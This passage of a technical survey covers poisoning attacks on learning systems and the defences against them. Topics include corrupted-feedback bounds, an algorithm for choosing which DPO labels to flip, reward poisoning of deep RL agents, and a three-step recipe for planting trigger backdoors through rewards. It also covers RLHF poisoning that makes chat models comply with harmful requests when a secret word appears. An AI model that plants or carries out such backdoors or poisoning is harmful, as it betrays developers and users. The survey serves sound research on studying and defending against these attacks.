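Apart from κ, this is the same as the bound for numerical rewards. Under Bradley–Terry, the slope is 0.25 for evenly matched options, 0.105 when one option's score is 2 higher, and 0.018 when it is 4 higher. With ten features, a million rounds and 1,000 flips, the bound is about 190,000 if scores differ by at most 2, and about 1.1 million if they differ by at most 4. The learner could lose at most 4 million in the first case and 8 million in the second.

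No algorithm can improve on this bound for every curve. In the proof for the corruption term, one of d options beats each of the others with probability 3/4, and the rest are equal. Whenever the learner picks the good option, the adversary replaces the result with a coin toss, until it has done so C times. Each round involves two options, so after dC/4 rounds at least half the options have appeared fewer than C times. If the good option is one of these, the learner has no information about which option is good and has lost a fixed amount in nearly every round. The total loss is therefore of order dC. Di and colleagues get the factor 1/κ by making the curve flatter and stretching the scores by the same factor. The learner sees the same winners, but each mistake adds 1/κ times as much loss.

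The proof of the lower bound uses a straight line in place of the Bradley–Terry curve. For Bradley–Terry, Di and colleagues give a second algorithm that removes the factor of 1/κ from the leading term in T. As the learner improves, it mostly compares good options with each other, where scores are close and the curve is steep. The corruption term still has a factor of 1/κ because an attacker who sees the pair can save the flips for one-sided comparisons, where each flip distorts the scores most. The lower bound therefore doesn't settle whether a better algorithm for Bradley–Terry could remove the factor from the corruption term too.

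If the learner doesn't know C, the number of flipped comparisons, it has to assume an upper limit on it. As with numerical rewards, the learner can tolerate about √T flips over T rounds without raising the order of its regret.

### Errors that fade over time

People often judge badly at first and improve as they learn what they like. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked whether such feedback is easier to learn from than arbitrarily corrupted feedback. In their model, an error in round t shifts the perceived difference in utility between two options by at most about t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1, so the total over T rounds is at most of order T^ρ. They prove that any learner's regret can be of order d times the larger of √T and T^ρ, even if the learner knows ρ. This has the same form as the lower bounds for arbitrary corruption.

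An example with two options shows why it doesn't help the learner that the errors fade. With ρ = 0.75 and a million rounds, the limit on the shift falls from 1 in the first round to 0.1 in round 10,000 and 0.03 in the last. If the utilities of the two options differ by 0.03, the limit never drops below that difference, so the errors can cancel it in every round and make the feedback as random as fair coin tosses. Always picking the worse option loses 30,000, and guessing loses half of that. In general, errors can hide a difference of T^(ρ−1) for all T rounds and cause a loss of order T^ρ, even without the larger errors allowed early on.

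Cheng and colleagues study a continuous range of options with a curved utility function. The lower bound is harder to prove in this case because the learner can compare options that are far apart, whose difference is too large for the errors to hide. Their proof instead measures how far small shifts in every round can distort the learner's estimate of the whole function. Their algorithm nearly matches the lower bound when ρ is known.

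The paper describes its result only as a "hint" that fading errors are no easier to handle than arbitrary corruption, because the earlier bounds for arbitrary corruption apply to different settings. It leaves open whether arbitrary corruption could be worse in the setting it studies.

### Several imperfect sources

Developers often collect labels from several annotators or automated judges. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that acts over T episodes. In each episode, M sources compare the agent's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the agent may deviate from the ideal probability by a total of at most ω over all episodes.

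Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons where imperfect labels could do the most damage. With T episodes and M sources, its regret is of order √(T/M) + ω, and they prove that no algorithm can do better than the larger of these two terms. Adding sources reduces the error from random disagreement but not from a shared bias. With a million episodes, going from one source to 25 cuts the first term from 1,000 to 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Once ω is well above 200, more sources make little difference.

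A learner that pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased can do much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which its regret is of order ω√T. For ω = 100 this is 100,000, compared with 300 for their algorithm.

The limit ω applies to each source separately, which makes the result less useful against a single malicious annotator. If one source lies in every episode, ω must be of order T to cover it, and the bound then guarantees nothing, even if the other 24 sources are honest. The result is better suited to small biases spread over all the sources.

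### Training on a fixed preference dataset

Language models usually train on preference data collected beforehand, a setting known as offline reinforcement learning from human feedback (offline RLHF). In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker can inspect the whole dataset and change a share ε of the records in any way, including both the labels and the behaviour that people compared.

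The main tool is a trimmed fit, in which the learner fits a Bradley–Terry model, drops the share ε of records to which the model assigns the lowest likelihood, refits it to the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving. If the attacker has also changed the behaviour, the learner first filters out records with unusual features. It then uses a robust offline learning method to choose a policy based on the scores from the trimmed fit.

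If an attacker flips ten of A's wins in the pair that A won 88–12, the record becomes 78–22 and A's estimated lead falls from 1.99 to 1.27. Trimming 10% removes ten of B's wins, which makes the record 78–12 and brings the lead back up to 1.87. Without an attack, the same trimming would turn 88–12 into 88–2 and raise the lead to 3.78. Trimming can also help the attacker. If a pair starts at 52–48, ten flips make it 42–58, and trimming then removes ten of A's remaining wins, leaving 32–58.

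The learner therefore cannot tell a false majority from a true one using a single pair. It needs evidence from other records with overlapping features, so the guarantees depend on how well the dataset covers the possible features. With full coverage, the bound on the policy's shortfall relative to the best policy is nearly proportional to ε, the corrupted share of the data. Under two weaker conditions, the bound grows as √ε or as ε^(1/4). Cutting the corrupted share from 1% to 0.01% reduces these three bounds by factors of about 100, 10 and 3.

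The bounds also grow quickly with the number of steps, H, and the number of features, d. The √ε bound scales with H² · d^(3/2). With ten steps, ten features and 1% corruption, the bound is 316, ignoring constants, but no policy in this model could fall short by more than about 63. As with numerical rewards, a larger dataset does not remove the loss if the attacker's share stays the same.

### How an attacker can choose which labels to flip

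Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who tries to give a DPO-trained model particular parameters by flipping as few preference labels as possible. They consider log-linear policies, in which each answer has a fixed list of features and the model learns one weight for each.

In this setting, flipping a label changes that record's effect on the weights by a fixed amount. Let v be the winner's features minus the loser's, and p the probability that the model currently assigns to the recorded label. Training on the record moves the weights in the direction of v with strength β(1 − p), where β is a constant in the DPO loss. After a flip, it moves them in the opposite direction with strength βp. The total change is β(1 − p) + βp = β, whatever p is, so the attacker can calculate the effect of every possible flip before training starts.

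Training ends where all the pulls cancel out, including one from a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting point. The attacker calculates the total pull that the clean dataset would exert at the target weights, and looks for a set of flips that cancels it. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, but Yang and colleagues offer two methods. One uses lattice reduction, a technique for finding short combinations of vectors, and adds a penalty for each flip. It looks for the fewest flips but becomes slow on large datasets. The other is greedy:

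1. Flip the label whose effect lines up best with the pull that remains.
2. Subtract that effect from the remaining pull.
3. Repeat until the remainder is small enough or the budget of flips runs out.

If the remainder is small, training provably ends near the target weights. The greedy method is guaranteed to find a given successful set of flips if the effects of different flips point in sufficiently different directions. For ten flips with effects of equal size, this guarantee requires the cosine of the angle between any two effects to be below 1/19, or about 0.05.

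Any attack of this kind is also limited, because each flip can cancel a pull of at most 2β. If β is 0.1 and the average pull per record at the target is 0.002, then 10,000 records have a total pull of 20, and the attacker needs at least 100 flips. A million similar records would require at least 10,000. For this type of model, the minimum number of flips therefore grows with the dataset, staying at 1% of the records in this example. Yang and colleagues report a similar result from *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) for attackers who add new records instead of flipping labels.

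A stricter limit applies when the records differ more from one another. If each flip has an effect of size 1 and the cosine between any two effects is at most 0.2, ten flips can cancel a total pull of at most 5.3, whereas ten flips with identical effects could cancel 10. A dataset with many near-duplicate comparisons is therefore easier to attack in principle, although they also make it harder for the greedy method to find the right set of flips.

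Yang and colleagues tested the lattice and greedy methods on records from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. With 50 records and a seven-flip attack to find, both recovered exactly the right seven labels, the lattice method in 0.69 seconds and the greedy method in 0.00014 seconds. After retraining, the probabilities the model assigned to answers differed by 0.224 from the cleanly trained model's and by 0.012 from the target's. On artificial data, the theory guaranteed that the greedy method would find attacks of up to three flips, and it still found most of the correct labels in larger attacks.

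In all these tests, the researchers set the target to the result of flipping a randomly chosen set of labels, which guaranteed that a successful attack existed. The tests show that an attacker can quickly find such a set when one exists, but not that one exists for a target someone would want, such as a model that recommends a certain product. The attacker also needs to know the model's features. In a network whose features change during training, the effect of a flip generally changes too.

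### Correcting the DPO loss for random flips

If labels flip at random with a known probability, a learner can correct for them without knowing which ones are wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the correction for DPO. Let ε now be the flip rate, L the ordinary DPO loss on the true label and L′ the loss on the opposite label. On average,

- the loss on the recorded label is (1 − ε)L + εL′
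- the loss on the opposite of the recorded label is (1 − ε)L′ + εL.

Multiplying the first line by 1 − ε, the second by ε, and subtracting removes L′ and leaves (1 − 2ε)L. The corrected loss is therefore

[(1 − ε) · loss on recorded label − ε · loss on opposite label] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the model assigns 88% probability to the true label, so that the loss is L = 0.128 for the true label and L′ = 2.120 for the opposite label. With a flip rate of 10%, the corrected loss is −0.121 when the label is recorded correctly and 2.369 when it is flipped. The average of these two values, weighted 90% and 10%, is 0.128, which equals the loss on clean data.

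An earlier method, conservative DPO, adds the second term instead of subtracting it and doesn't divide by 1 − 2ε, so its average differs from the clean loss. At a flip rate of 10%, it doesn't raise the probability of a recorded label above 90%, because it treats every label as 10% likely to be wrong.

For log-linear policies with d parameters, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the corrected method's error is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where n is the number of records and ε is the flip rate. A flip rate of 10% multiplies the error by 1.25, which the learner can offset with about 1.6 times as much data. A rate of 40% multiplies it by 5, which takes 25 times as much. This guarantee is much better than Mandal and colleagues' bounds against an attacker, where more data doesn't help if the corrupted share stays constant.

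The correction depends on every label having the same chance of being wrong. Suppose a dataset has two unrelated pairs with 100 labels each, and 60% of people prefer A to B in both. A flip rate ε of 10% means 20 flips. The table compares random flips with an attacker who flips 20 of A's wins in the first pair. If the model can fit a pair separately, the correction turns a recorded share p into (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

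| | Recorded share for A | Corrected share for A |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips, first pair | 58% | 60% |
| Random flips, second pair | 58% | 60% |
| Chosen flips, first pair | 40% | 37.5% |
| Chosen flips, second pair | 60% | 62.5% |

With random flips, the correction recovers the true preference in both pairs. With chosen flips, it strengthens the false majority in the first pair and exaggerates the true majority in the second, even though the learner knows the overall flip rate exactly. For a single pair, the correction can't move a share across 50%. It also multiplies the effect of each flip by 1/(1 − 2ε).

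In practice, nobody knows the flip rate, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the value that works best on held-out data. An attacker who can also flip labels in that data could skew the choice.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected loss on generating film reviews and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. It was more robust than ordinary and conservative DPO, but they had flipped the labels at random. Yang and colleagues used deliberately constructed flips, but trained with ordinary DPO. Di and colleagues tested their weighted learner against several types of adversarial flips on synthetic data, and it outperformed existing dueling bandit algorithms. But that learner chooses its own comparisons, which a model trained on a fixed dataset can't do.

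## Experiments on simulated reinforcement learning agents

The theorems about multi-step agents cover learners that keep a table of values or work with a fixed set of features. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table, and its features change throughout training. Researchers have few guarantees about how quickly such a learner's regret grows, so they mostly use simulations to measure how much tampering an attack requires.

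Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the missing guarantee with an assumption. They assume that an efficient learner, after T steps in an unchanging environment, will with probability at least 1 − p have found a near-optimal policy, and that its actions along the way will have differed from the optimal ones by at most δ on average. The distance between two actions is 0 or 1 when the agent chooses from a list, and a fraction between 0 and 1 when it sets continuous quantities such as motor forces.

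The attacker exploits this by giving each action in each state a fixed false reward. The agent then trains in what looks like another unchanging environment, so the assumption still applies. If the false rewards differ from the true ones only for actions that look bad in the altered environment, the agent soon stops taking those actions, and the attacker rarely has to alter a reward. When the agent chooses from a list, the attacker alters at most a share (1 − p)δ + p of all steps, or about 6% with δ = 5% and p = 1%. The oracle attack on bandits works in the same way, but the total change it makes to rewards grows only as log T, whereas a fixed share of steps grows in proportion to T.

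### Making a deep learner fail

The attacker in these experiments sees each state, action and true reward during training, but doesn't know the learning algorithm or how the environment works. Its only aim is to make the agent perform badly. Xu and colleagues designed two attacks for this setting, both of which pick a random action for each state. Action evasion penalises the agent for taking that action, while action inducing penalises it for taking any other. Evasion suits a maze with only one way through, because it probably penalises a necessary turn somewhere. In an open room the agent can walk around any penalised direction, so inducing does more harm by making it wander at random.

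The attacks were tested on eight standard simulated tasks with six learning algorithms, and each experiment was repeated ten times. In one task, Hopper, a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. The attacker could alter the reward at a limited number of steps, by up to 25 each time. For comparison, a third attack altered rewards at random times. The table shows the true score of the best policy found during 600,000 training steps by each of two algorithms, TD3 and SAC. Without an attack, both scored about 3,500.

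| Learner | Attack | 0.1% of steps | 0.5% of steps | 1% of steps | 2% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Random times | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3 | Action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3 | Action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |
| SAC | Random times | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC | Action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC | Action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |

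Evasion ruined both learners by altering 2% of steps, while the same number of randomly timed changes did little. Inducing was less reliable. It did less damage to both learners at 2% than at 1%, probably because results varied widely between runs.

The share of steps understates how much the attacker changed. Hopper's rewards average at most about 4 per step, so a change of 25 is six times that. Changes to 1% of steps can add up to 150,000, or about 7% of what a fully trained agent would earn over the whole run.

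The attacks also failed in a few cases. One was a spacecraft-landing task in which the learner used a version of DQN, an algorithm that estimates Q-values with a neural network. Xu and colleagues suggest that their assumption about efficient learners may not hold there. They checked the assumption more directly in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, and found that after the first few rounds of training the agent rarely took the actions that the attacker would penalise.

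The experiments also included flipping the sign of every reward, an attack other researchers had used to test a robust learner. This makes the worst policy look best, but the attacker has to change the reward at every step. With a limit of 1% of steps, the budget runs out almost immediately, and TD3 still scored 3,157 on Hopper. A learner that survives this test may therefore have little protection against an attacker who uses the same budget more carefully.

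An earlier attack, VA2C-P, uses knowledge of the learning algorithm. In a swimming task under VA2C-P's budget rules, the agent's average reward was 30.1 without an attack, 25.5 under VA2C-P and 14.8 under the evasion attack. The evasion attack also ran about 50 times faster than VA2C-P. This comparison covers only one task, and the learner was weak compared with the same algorithm in the main experiments.

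### Forcing a particular policy

Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the attacker a target policy. The attacker subtracts

Δ · distance(action taken, target action)

from each reward, where Δ is the largest allowed change. This requires no knowledge of the true rewards. If the target is optimal under the altered rewards and the learner is efficient there, the average distance from the target is at most δ + p, and the total change is at most (δ + p) · Δ · T.

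The table gives some of the results. A random target policy usually earns little reward, an expert target performs as well as any that an efficient learner could find, and a medium target falls in between. An attacker might choose an expert target because it includes behaviour the attacker wants and its high score makes the attack harder to notice.

| Task and learner | Target | Δ | Distance without attack | Distance under attack | Average change per step |
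|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | Random | 5 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | Expert | 5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| CartPole, dueling DQN | Expert | 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper, DDPG | Expert | 20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d, SAC | Medium | 30 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 9.9 |

In Acrobot and CartPole the agent chooses from a list of actions, so the distance is also the share of steps the attacker altered, which ranges from 2% to 24% in these rows. In Hopper and Walker2d the agent almost never matches the target action exactly, so the attacker changes almost every reward a little. The average change in Walker2d is 9.9 per step, about twice the average reward per step of a very good policy, although Xu and Singh describe the budgets as limited. Even so, the agent ended up only a third closer to the target.

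The size of Δ matters more than the total budget. When Δ was too small, the agent behaved almost as if there were no attack, presumably because the target was no longer the best policy under the altered rewards. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar threshold for agents with a table of Q-values.

Xu and Singh also made the attacker stop once the total change reached a fixed limit. As with bandits, the agent then rarely tried the other actions, so it stayed close to the target for a long time. Another attack, which also raised the reward for target actions, reached the same limit much sooner, and the agent then recovered faster. This agrees with the advice from research on bandits to lower the rewards of the other actions and leave the target's unchanged.

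Xu and Singh (2025), in *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call their attack universal because it works against any efficient learning algorithm. That claim depends on their assumption about what an efficient learner does, which must hold in both the original and the altered environment. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same idea to agents that train on a stored log, limiting both the change to each record and the total change.

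### Backdoors planted through rewards

Anyone watching a robot whose score had fallen from 3,500 to 55 would know something was wrong, but a backdoor would go unnoticed until its trigger appeared. An attacker who can alter both observations and rewards could plant such a backdoor.

1. Choose a trigger, such as a small patch in one corner of the camera image, and insert it at a small share of training steps.
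2. At those steps, report a high reward if the agent takes the target action and a low reward if it does anything else.
3. Leave all other steps unchanged, so that the agent also learns its ordinary task.

TrojDRL and *Sleepernets* are two attacks that plant backdoors through rewards.

An attacker choosing false rewards has to account for the later rewards the agent expects from each action. Suppose a car sees the trigger at a stop sign. Braking leads to a state worth 10, and driving on leads to a state worth 4. With γ = 0.9, these states contribute 9 and 3.6 to the two Q-values. If the attacker reports −1 for braking and 1 for driving on, the totals are 8 and 4.6, so the car still brakes. The false reward for driving on has to exceed the one for braking by more than 5.4. An attacker who can estimate the later rewards can subtract them from target Q-values of 0 and 1, reporting −9 for braking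 and −2.6 for driving on, and the car then drives on. A system that rejects rewards outside the range from −1 to 1 would block this particular attack.

Regret is a poor measure of a backdoor. If the trigger appears once in 100,000 steps, an agent can fail every time it appears and still lose almost no reward on average. Testers therefore need to measure how often the agent takes the target action when the trigger appears, which they can do only if they know the trigger or can find it.

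Most of these attacks also assume extensive access to the victim. *Fox in the Henhouse* criticises existing backdoor attacks for typically relying on access to the victim's parameters, rewards or observations. It instead plants a backdoor through a third-party policy that the victim trains with.

### Inferring the true rewards from the attack

The learners in the attack experiments had no defence. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, designed one that relies on the attacker changing the rewards as little as possible. Like Ma and colleagues' attacker, theirs makes the smallest change that puts the target policy ahead by a margin ε, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares. Here the margin applies to a policy's score, which is its expected total reward, discounted by γ and scaled by 1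 − γ.

The learner sees only the altered reward function, R̂, but it can work out which true reward functions would have led this attacker to R̂. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

maximise over π the minimum over R of score(π) under R, where R ranges over every reward function that this attack would have turned into R̂.

For example, a three-armed bandit might have recorded rewards of 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for C, with the attacker requiring a margin of ε = 0.1. Arm A looks best, so it must be the attacker's target. B is exactly 0.1 below A, as it would be if the attacker had stopped once the margin was large enough. C is further behind, so the attacker had no reason to change it. The smallest change that puts A 0.1 ahead of B raises A and lowers B by the same amount, x, so the true rewards are 0.5 − x for A and 0.4 + x for B, where x ≥ 0 is unknown.

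An undefended learner always picks A. The defence picks A half the time and B half the time, and earns 0.45 on average, whatever x is. If the true rewards were 0.2 for A and 0.7 for B, the defence would earn 0.45 and the undefended learner 0.2. If nobody had altered the rewards, the defence would earn 0.05 less than always picking A.

For agents that take many steps, the learner looks for policies that differ from the target policy in a single action and score exactly ε lower. It then solves a linear program that maximises the recorded score, with one constraint for each of these policies. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's true score is at least as high as its recorded score. The learner can calculate the recorded score, so it has a lower bound on its true score without knowing the true rewards.

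In Banihashem and colleagues' example, an agent moves left or right along a chain of four states. The best policy has a true score of 0.34, the target policy scores −0.42, and the defence scores 0.03, which recovers about 60% of the loss. The researchers also derive bounds on the defence's loss relative to the target's, under a condition on how the two policies visit the states. Without that condition, the defence can do worse than the target policy.

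An attacker can also defeat the defence by changing rewards slightly more than necessary. If the attacker had lowered B to 0.3 in the example, no arm would lie exactly 0.1 below A, so the learner would trust the recorded rewards and always pick A. When ε is unknown, the learner assumes an upper limit on it, but an attacker can choose a margin above that limit. The method also requires a finite number of states and known transition probabilities, so it doesn't apply directly to the deep learners that Xu and colleagues attacked.

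### Training a learner against an attacker

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to withstand false rewards. The transformer reads a record of its recent actions and rewards and predicts the best next action. After ordinary training on many tasks, it trains further against 200 attackers, one per task. Each attacker learns to give false rewards that lower the transformer's true reward, while the transformer learns to predict the best action despite them. The transformer's weights stay fixed when it is given a new task.

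The main test used bandits with five arms and 500 rounds. The attacker saw the true reward and altered it in a random 40% of rounds. A fixed attacker added the same amount to a given arm's reward each time, while an adaptive attacker was itself a transformer that took the learner's past actions as input. The table gives average regret over ten runs, with attackers trained against the defended learner. Picking arms at random would give a regret of about 167.

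| Learner | No attack | Fixed attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained against an adaptive attacker | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| Transformer trained against a fixed attacker | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Transformer without the defence | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.1 | 106.3 | 90.2 |
| UCB with trimmed averages | 15.8 | 88.4 | 85.1 |

Training against a fixed attacker reduced regret from 61.6 to 22.8 when the learner faced that kind of attacker. Against an adaptive attacker, the same training reduced regret only from 97.9 to 88.1, a difference well within the margin of error of about 20 on each figure. Training against the adaptive attacker reduced regret under adaptive attack to 37.1, but nearly doubled regret when there was no attack.

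The bandit theorems can't explain the low figures. The paper estimates the total corruption at about 120, so a bound of order KC would allow extra regret of about 600, far more than the regret from picking arms at random. This attacker is weaker than the one in the theorems because it can't choose which rounds to corrupt. Suppose an arm's true mean is 0.8 and the attacker subtracts 2 from about 40% of its rewards. The arm's recorded average is then 0, but the unchanged rewards still cluster around 0.8 and the rest around −1.2. A learner trained on such attacks can learn to trust the larger cluster. An adaptive attacker can vary the changes to make the clusters harder to distinguish.

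Algorithms with theoretical guarantees did badly in such short runs. With the settings its designers recommend for an unknown amount of corruption, one robust version of Thompson sampling had a regret of about 49 without any attack, compared with 9 for the ordinary version. It beat ordinary Thompson sampling under attack only after the researchers lowered its assumed corruption to 0.5, far below the real amount.

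The defence also worked in a small grid world with two goals. When each learner faced a fixed attacker trained against it, the defended transformer earned a reward of 242 per episode and the undefended one earned 144. Without an attack, the defended transformer earned 267 and the undefended one 307. A standard policy-gradient method earned 229 under its own attacker, but it first needed 100 episodes of practice on the task, while the transformer needed none.

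Some evidence suggests that the protection extends to larger attacks. A transformer trained against attackers with a budget of 1 had a regret of 34.9 when the budget rose to 5. However, Thompson sampling also did better against a budget of 5 than against 3, with a regret of about 65 instead of 107, so the stronger attackers had probably not finished learning. The defence requires someone to supply the best action for every training task. When the researchers replaced 30% of those actions with the second-best arm, regret under a fixed attack rose from 24 to 41.

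### Simulated rewards and direct access

Xu and colleagues justify their attacks by pointing out that robots and recommendation systems often learn from human feedback, which a malicious user could falsify. But in their experiments, the simulator calculated every true reward, and the attacker could change any of them before the agent saw it. A person who rates a robot on a five-star scale can't submit a penalty six times the normal reward. An attacker who rates one session in a hundred would also miss most of the actions they want to discourage. An attacker who alters 1% of steps after inspecting all of them has far more influence than one who sees only 1%.

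The simulator also makes the damage easy to measure, because researchers can always score a policy on the true rewards. A developer who could do the same, even on a small scale, would notice most untargeted attacks before releasing the agent. Backdoors and attacks that push the agent towards a high-scoring target policy would be much harder to catch this way.

Attackers who respond to a defence are rare in these experiments. The evasion and inducing attacks follow a fixed rule against learners that do nothing to resist, and Banihashem and colleagues' attacker doesn't know that the learner will reason about the attacker's budget. The in-context study included an adaptive attacker, but it could alter only rewards, in rounds that it didn't choose.

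## Experiments that poison the preference data of language models

An attacker who poisons a language model's preference data has much less control than the attacker in the simulated tasks, who could see every action and alter any reward. They write or relabel some of the comparisons but can't interfere with the training that follows. A company might hire the attacker as an annotator, or download a public dataset to which the attacker has added records. Most of these experiments use the dialogue data that Anthropic released in 2022, in which the annotator who wrote each prompt also chose between the two answers.

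The effect of the poison then has to last through several stages of training. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the language model learns to imitate good answers. Next, they train the reward model. Finally, they update the policy, which is the language model itself, usually with PPO (proximal policy optimisation).

### Reward models learn the poison easily

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to plant a backdoor that would make a chat model comply with any harmful request containing a secret word. Their simulated annotator added the word to some harmful prompts and marked the more harmful answer as better. They did this to a random share of about 42,500 comparisons and trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

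Without the trigger, the reward models scored the safer answer higher about as often as a clean model did, even when 10% of the data was poisoned. With the trigger, poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, cut this accuracy from 75% to 44%. At 4% it fell to about 30%, and further poisoning had little effect. Neither the choice of trigger nor the size of the reward model made a clear difference. Poisoning the comparisons with the most harmful answers worked about as well as poisoning random ones.

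At 44% accuracy, which is close to chance, the trigger mostly stops the reward model from telling safe answers from harmful ones. At 30% accuracy, the model scores the harmful answer higher in 70% of pairs. Rando and Tramèr found that the margins also grew with the poisoning rate.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who adds comparisons to a public dataset so that a model will mention a particular company or group in a positive or negative tone, without needing a trigger in the prompt. They tested 24 attacks, one for each combination of six targets, two tones and two datasets. The attacker added 3,500 comparisons to 349,000 from Reddit (1%) and 2,000 to 44,000 from Anthropic's data (4.6%). A language model wrote the poisoned answers by reworking good ones to mention the target.

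The poisoned reward models scored a poisoned answer above the human-preferred answer in an average of 80% to 95% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the tone. Clean reward models did so in 14% to 67%. Both kinds of model were about 72% accurate on ordinary comparisons, so a developer who checked only that figure would not notice the attack.

### Why the policy may not follow the reward model

Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the comparisons for the backdoor to survive PPO, ten times the rate that was enough to corrupt the reward model. During PPO, the policy generates answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can no longer choose or label the answers. The reward model's high scores for harmful answers affect the policy only once it generates such answers.

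Suppose the policy answers 1% of triggered requests harmfully at the start of PPO. If 0.5% of the prompts contain the trigger, only one training answer in 20,000 lets the reward model reinforce the backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it is one in 2,000. A higher rate therefore gives the policy more of these answers to learn from, and also strengthens the reward model's preferences. This assumes, as Rando and Tramèr do, that the developer uses the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO. With new prompts, the trigger wouldn't appear during PPO. They also found that less poison was enough when training ran longer or when the attacker poisoned only one topic, such as murder.

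Baumgärtner and colleagues used Best-of-N, a simpler method than PPO. For each prompt, the language model generates 32 answers, the reward model scores them, and the language model trains on the highest-scoring answer. They repeated this three times and counted an attack as successful if the share of answers containing the mention the attacker wanted kept rising and reached at least 10%.

By this measure, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. In all but one of the 18, the reward model had scored poisoned answers above people's preferred answers in at least 82.8% of pairs. The exception was a negative campaign against a soft drink, where the reward model did so in only 71.4% of pairs but the final model still produced the wanted mention 11.2% of the time. The 82.8% threshold comes from these 24 attacks on one language model and could differ for another model or a longer run.

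A poisoned answer that wins most pairwise comparisons may still not come first among 32 answers, because it has to beat the best of its 31 rivals, which is much harder than beating a typical one. By a rough calculation that assumes all scores follow bell curves of the same width, a poisoned answer that wins 82.8% of individual comparisons comes first about a quarter of the time, and one that wins 95.2% comes first about 60% of the time.

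The language model also has to produce the wanted mention on its own. Every attack succeeded when the model did so in more than 5.3% of its answers after supervised fine-tuning. At that rate, about 83% of prompts get at least one such mention in 32 answers, compared with only 3% of prompts at a rate of 0.1%. Once a few answers with the mention are selected, the model trains on them and produces more in the next round. In most experiments, one round at least doubled the frequency of mentions.

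Baumgärtner and colleagues describe RankPoison (2023) as an attack that flips selected labels so that the reward model favours longer answers, and the final model then writes longer ones. This was an easier target because a model's answers already vary in length, so the policy doesn't have to discover a new behaviour.

Positive campaigns worked much better than negative ones. After three rounds, at least 95% of answers praised the target in all six positive attacks on Anthropic's data and in four of the six on Reddit's. In five of the negative attacks, the share was 3% or less. The strongest attacks would be the easiest to notice, because the models praised the target even when the question was unrelated to it.

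Baumgärtner and colleagues had also added poisoned answers to the supervised fine-tuning data. To estimate the effect of poisoning only that data, they used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned language model's answers. It rarely chose answers containing the mention the attacker wanted until most of the available answers contained one. They therefore suggest taking the fine-tuning data and the preference data from different sources. The evidence for this defence is indirect, because they didn't retrain the language model on the clean reward model's choices.

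### Direct training on poisoned pairs

DPO seems to remove the attacker's main obstacle, because it trains the model directly on the attacker's comparisons, whether or not the model would have written those answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan and colleagues) with establishing that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO, and its own experiments also found DPO more vulnerable. With clean supervised fine-tuning, a backdoor planted by flipping 2% of DPO comparisons made a model comply with every harmful test request that contained the trigger. Flipping 5% of a reward model's comparisons had almost no effect after PPO.

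Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, had much less success with DPO. Their main attack, BenchDoor, hides poison in data that improves a model's benchmark scores, so developers have a reason to use it. In supervised fine-tuning, the backdoor appeared in 82% to 100% of held-out tests across 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, with poisoning rates of 2% to 10%. They then tried DPO with 10% poisoned comparisons, using a pipeline adapted from PoisonBench, an earlier benchmark for poisoned preference data. The trigger was any prompt about AI, and the attacker wanted the model to respond with an unsolicited negative opinion of AI.

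After training, the two models gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative in almost all the poisoned training pairs. The share rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and from 1.3% to 99.6% for a Qwen model with 7 billion. But on new prompts about AI, only 30% of Pythia's responses and 7% of Qwen's expressed the negative opinion, up from 1% for both before the attack.

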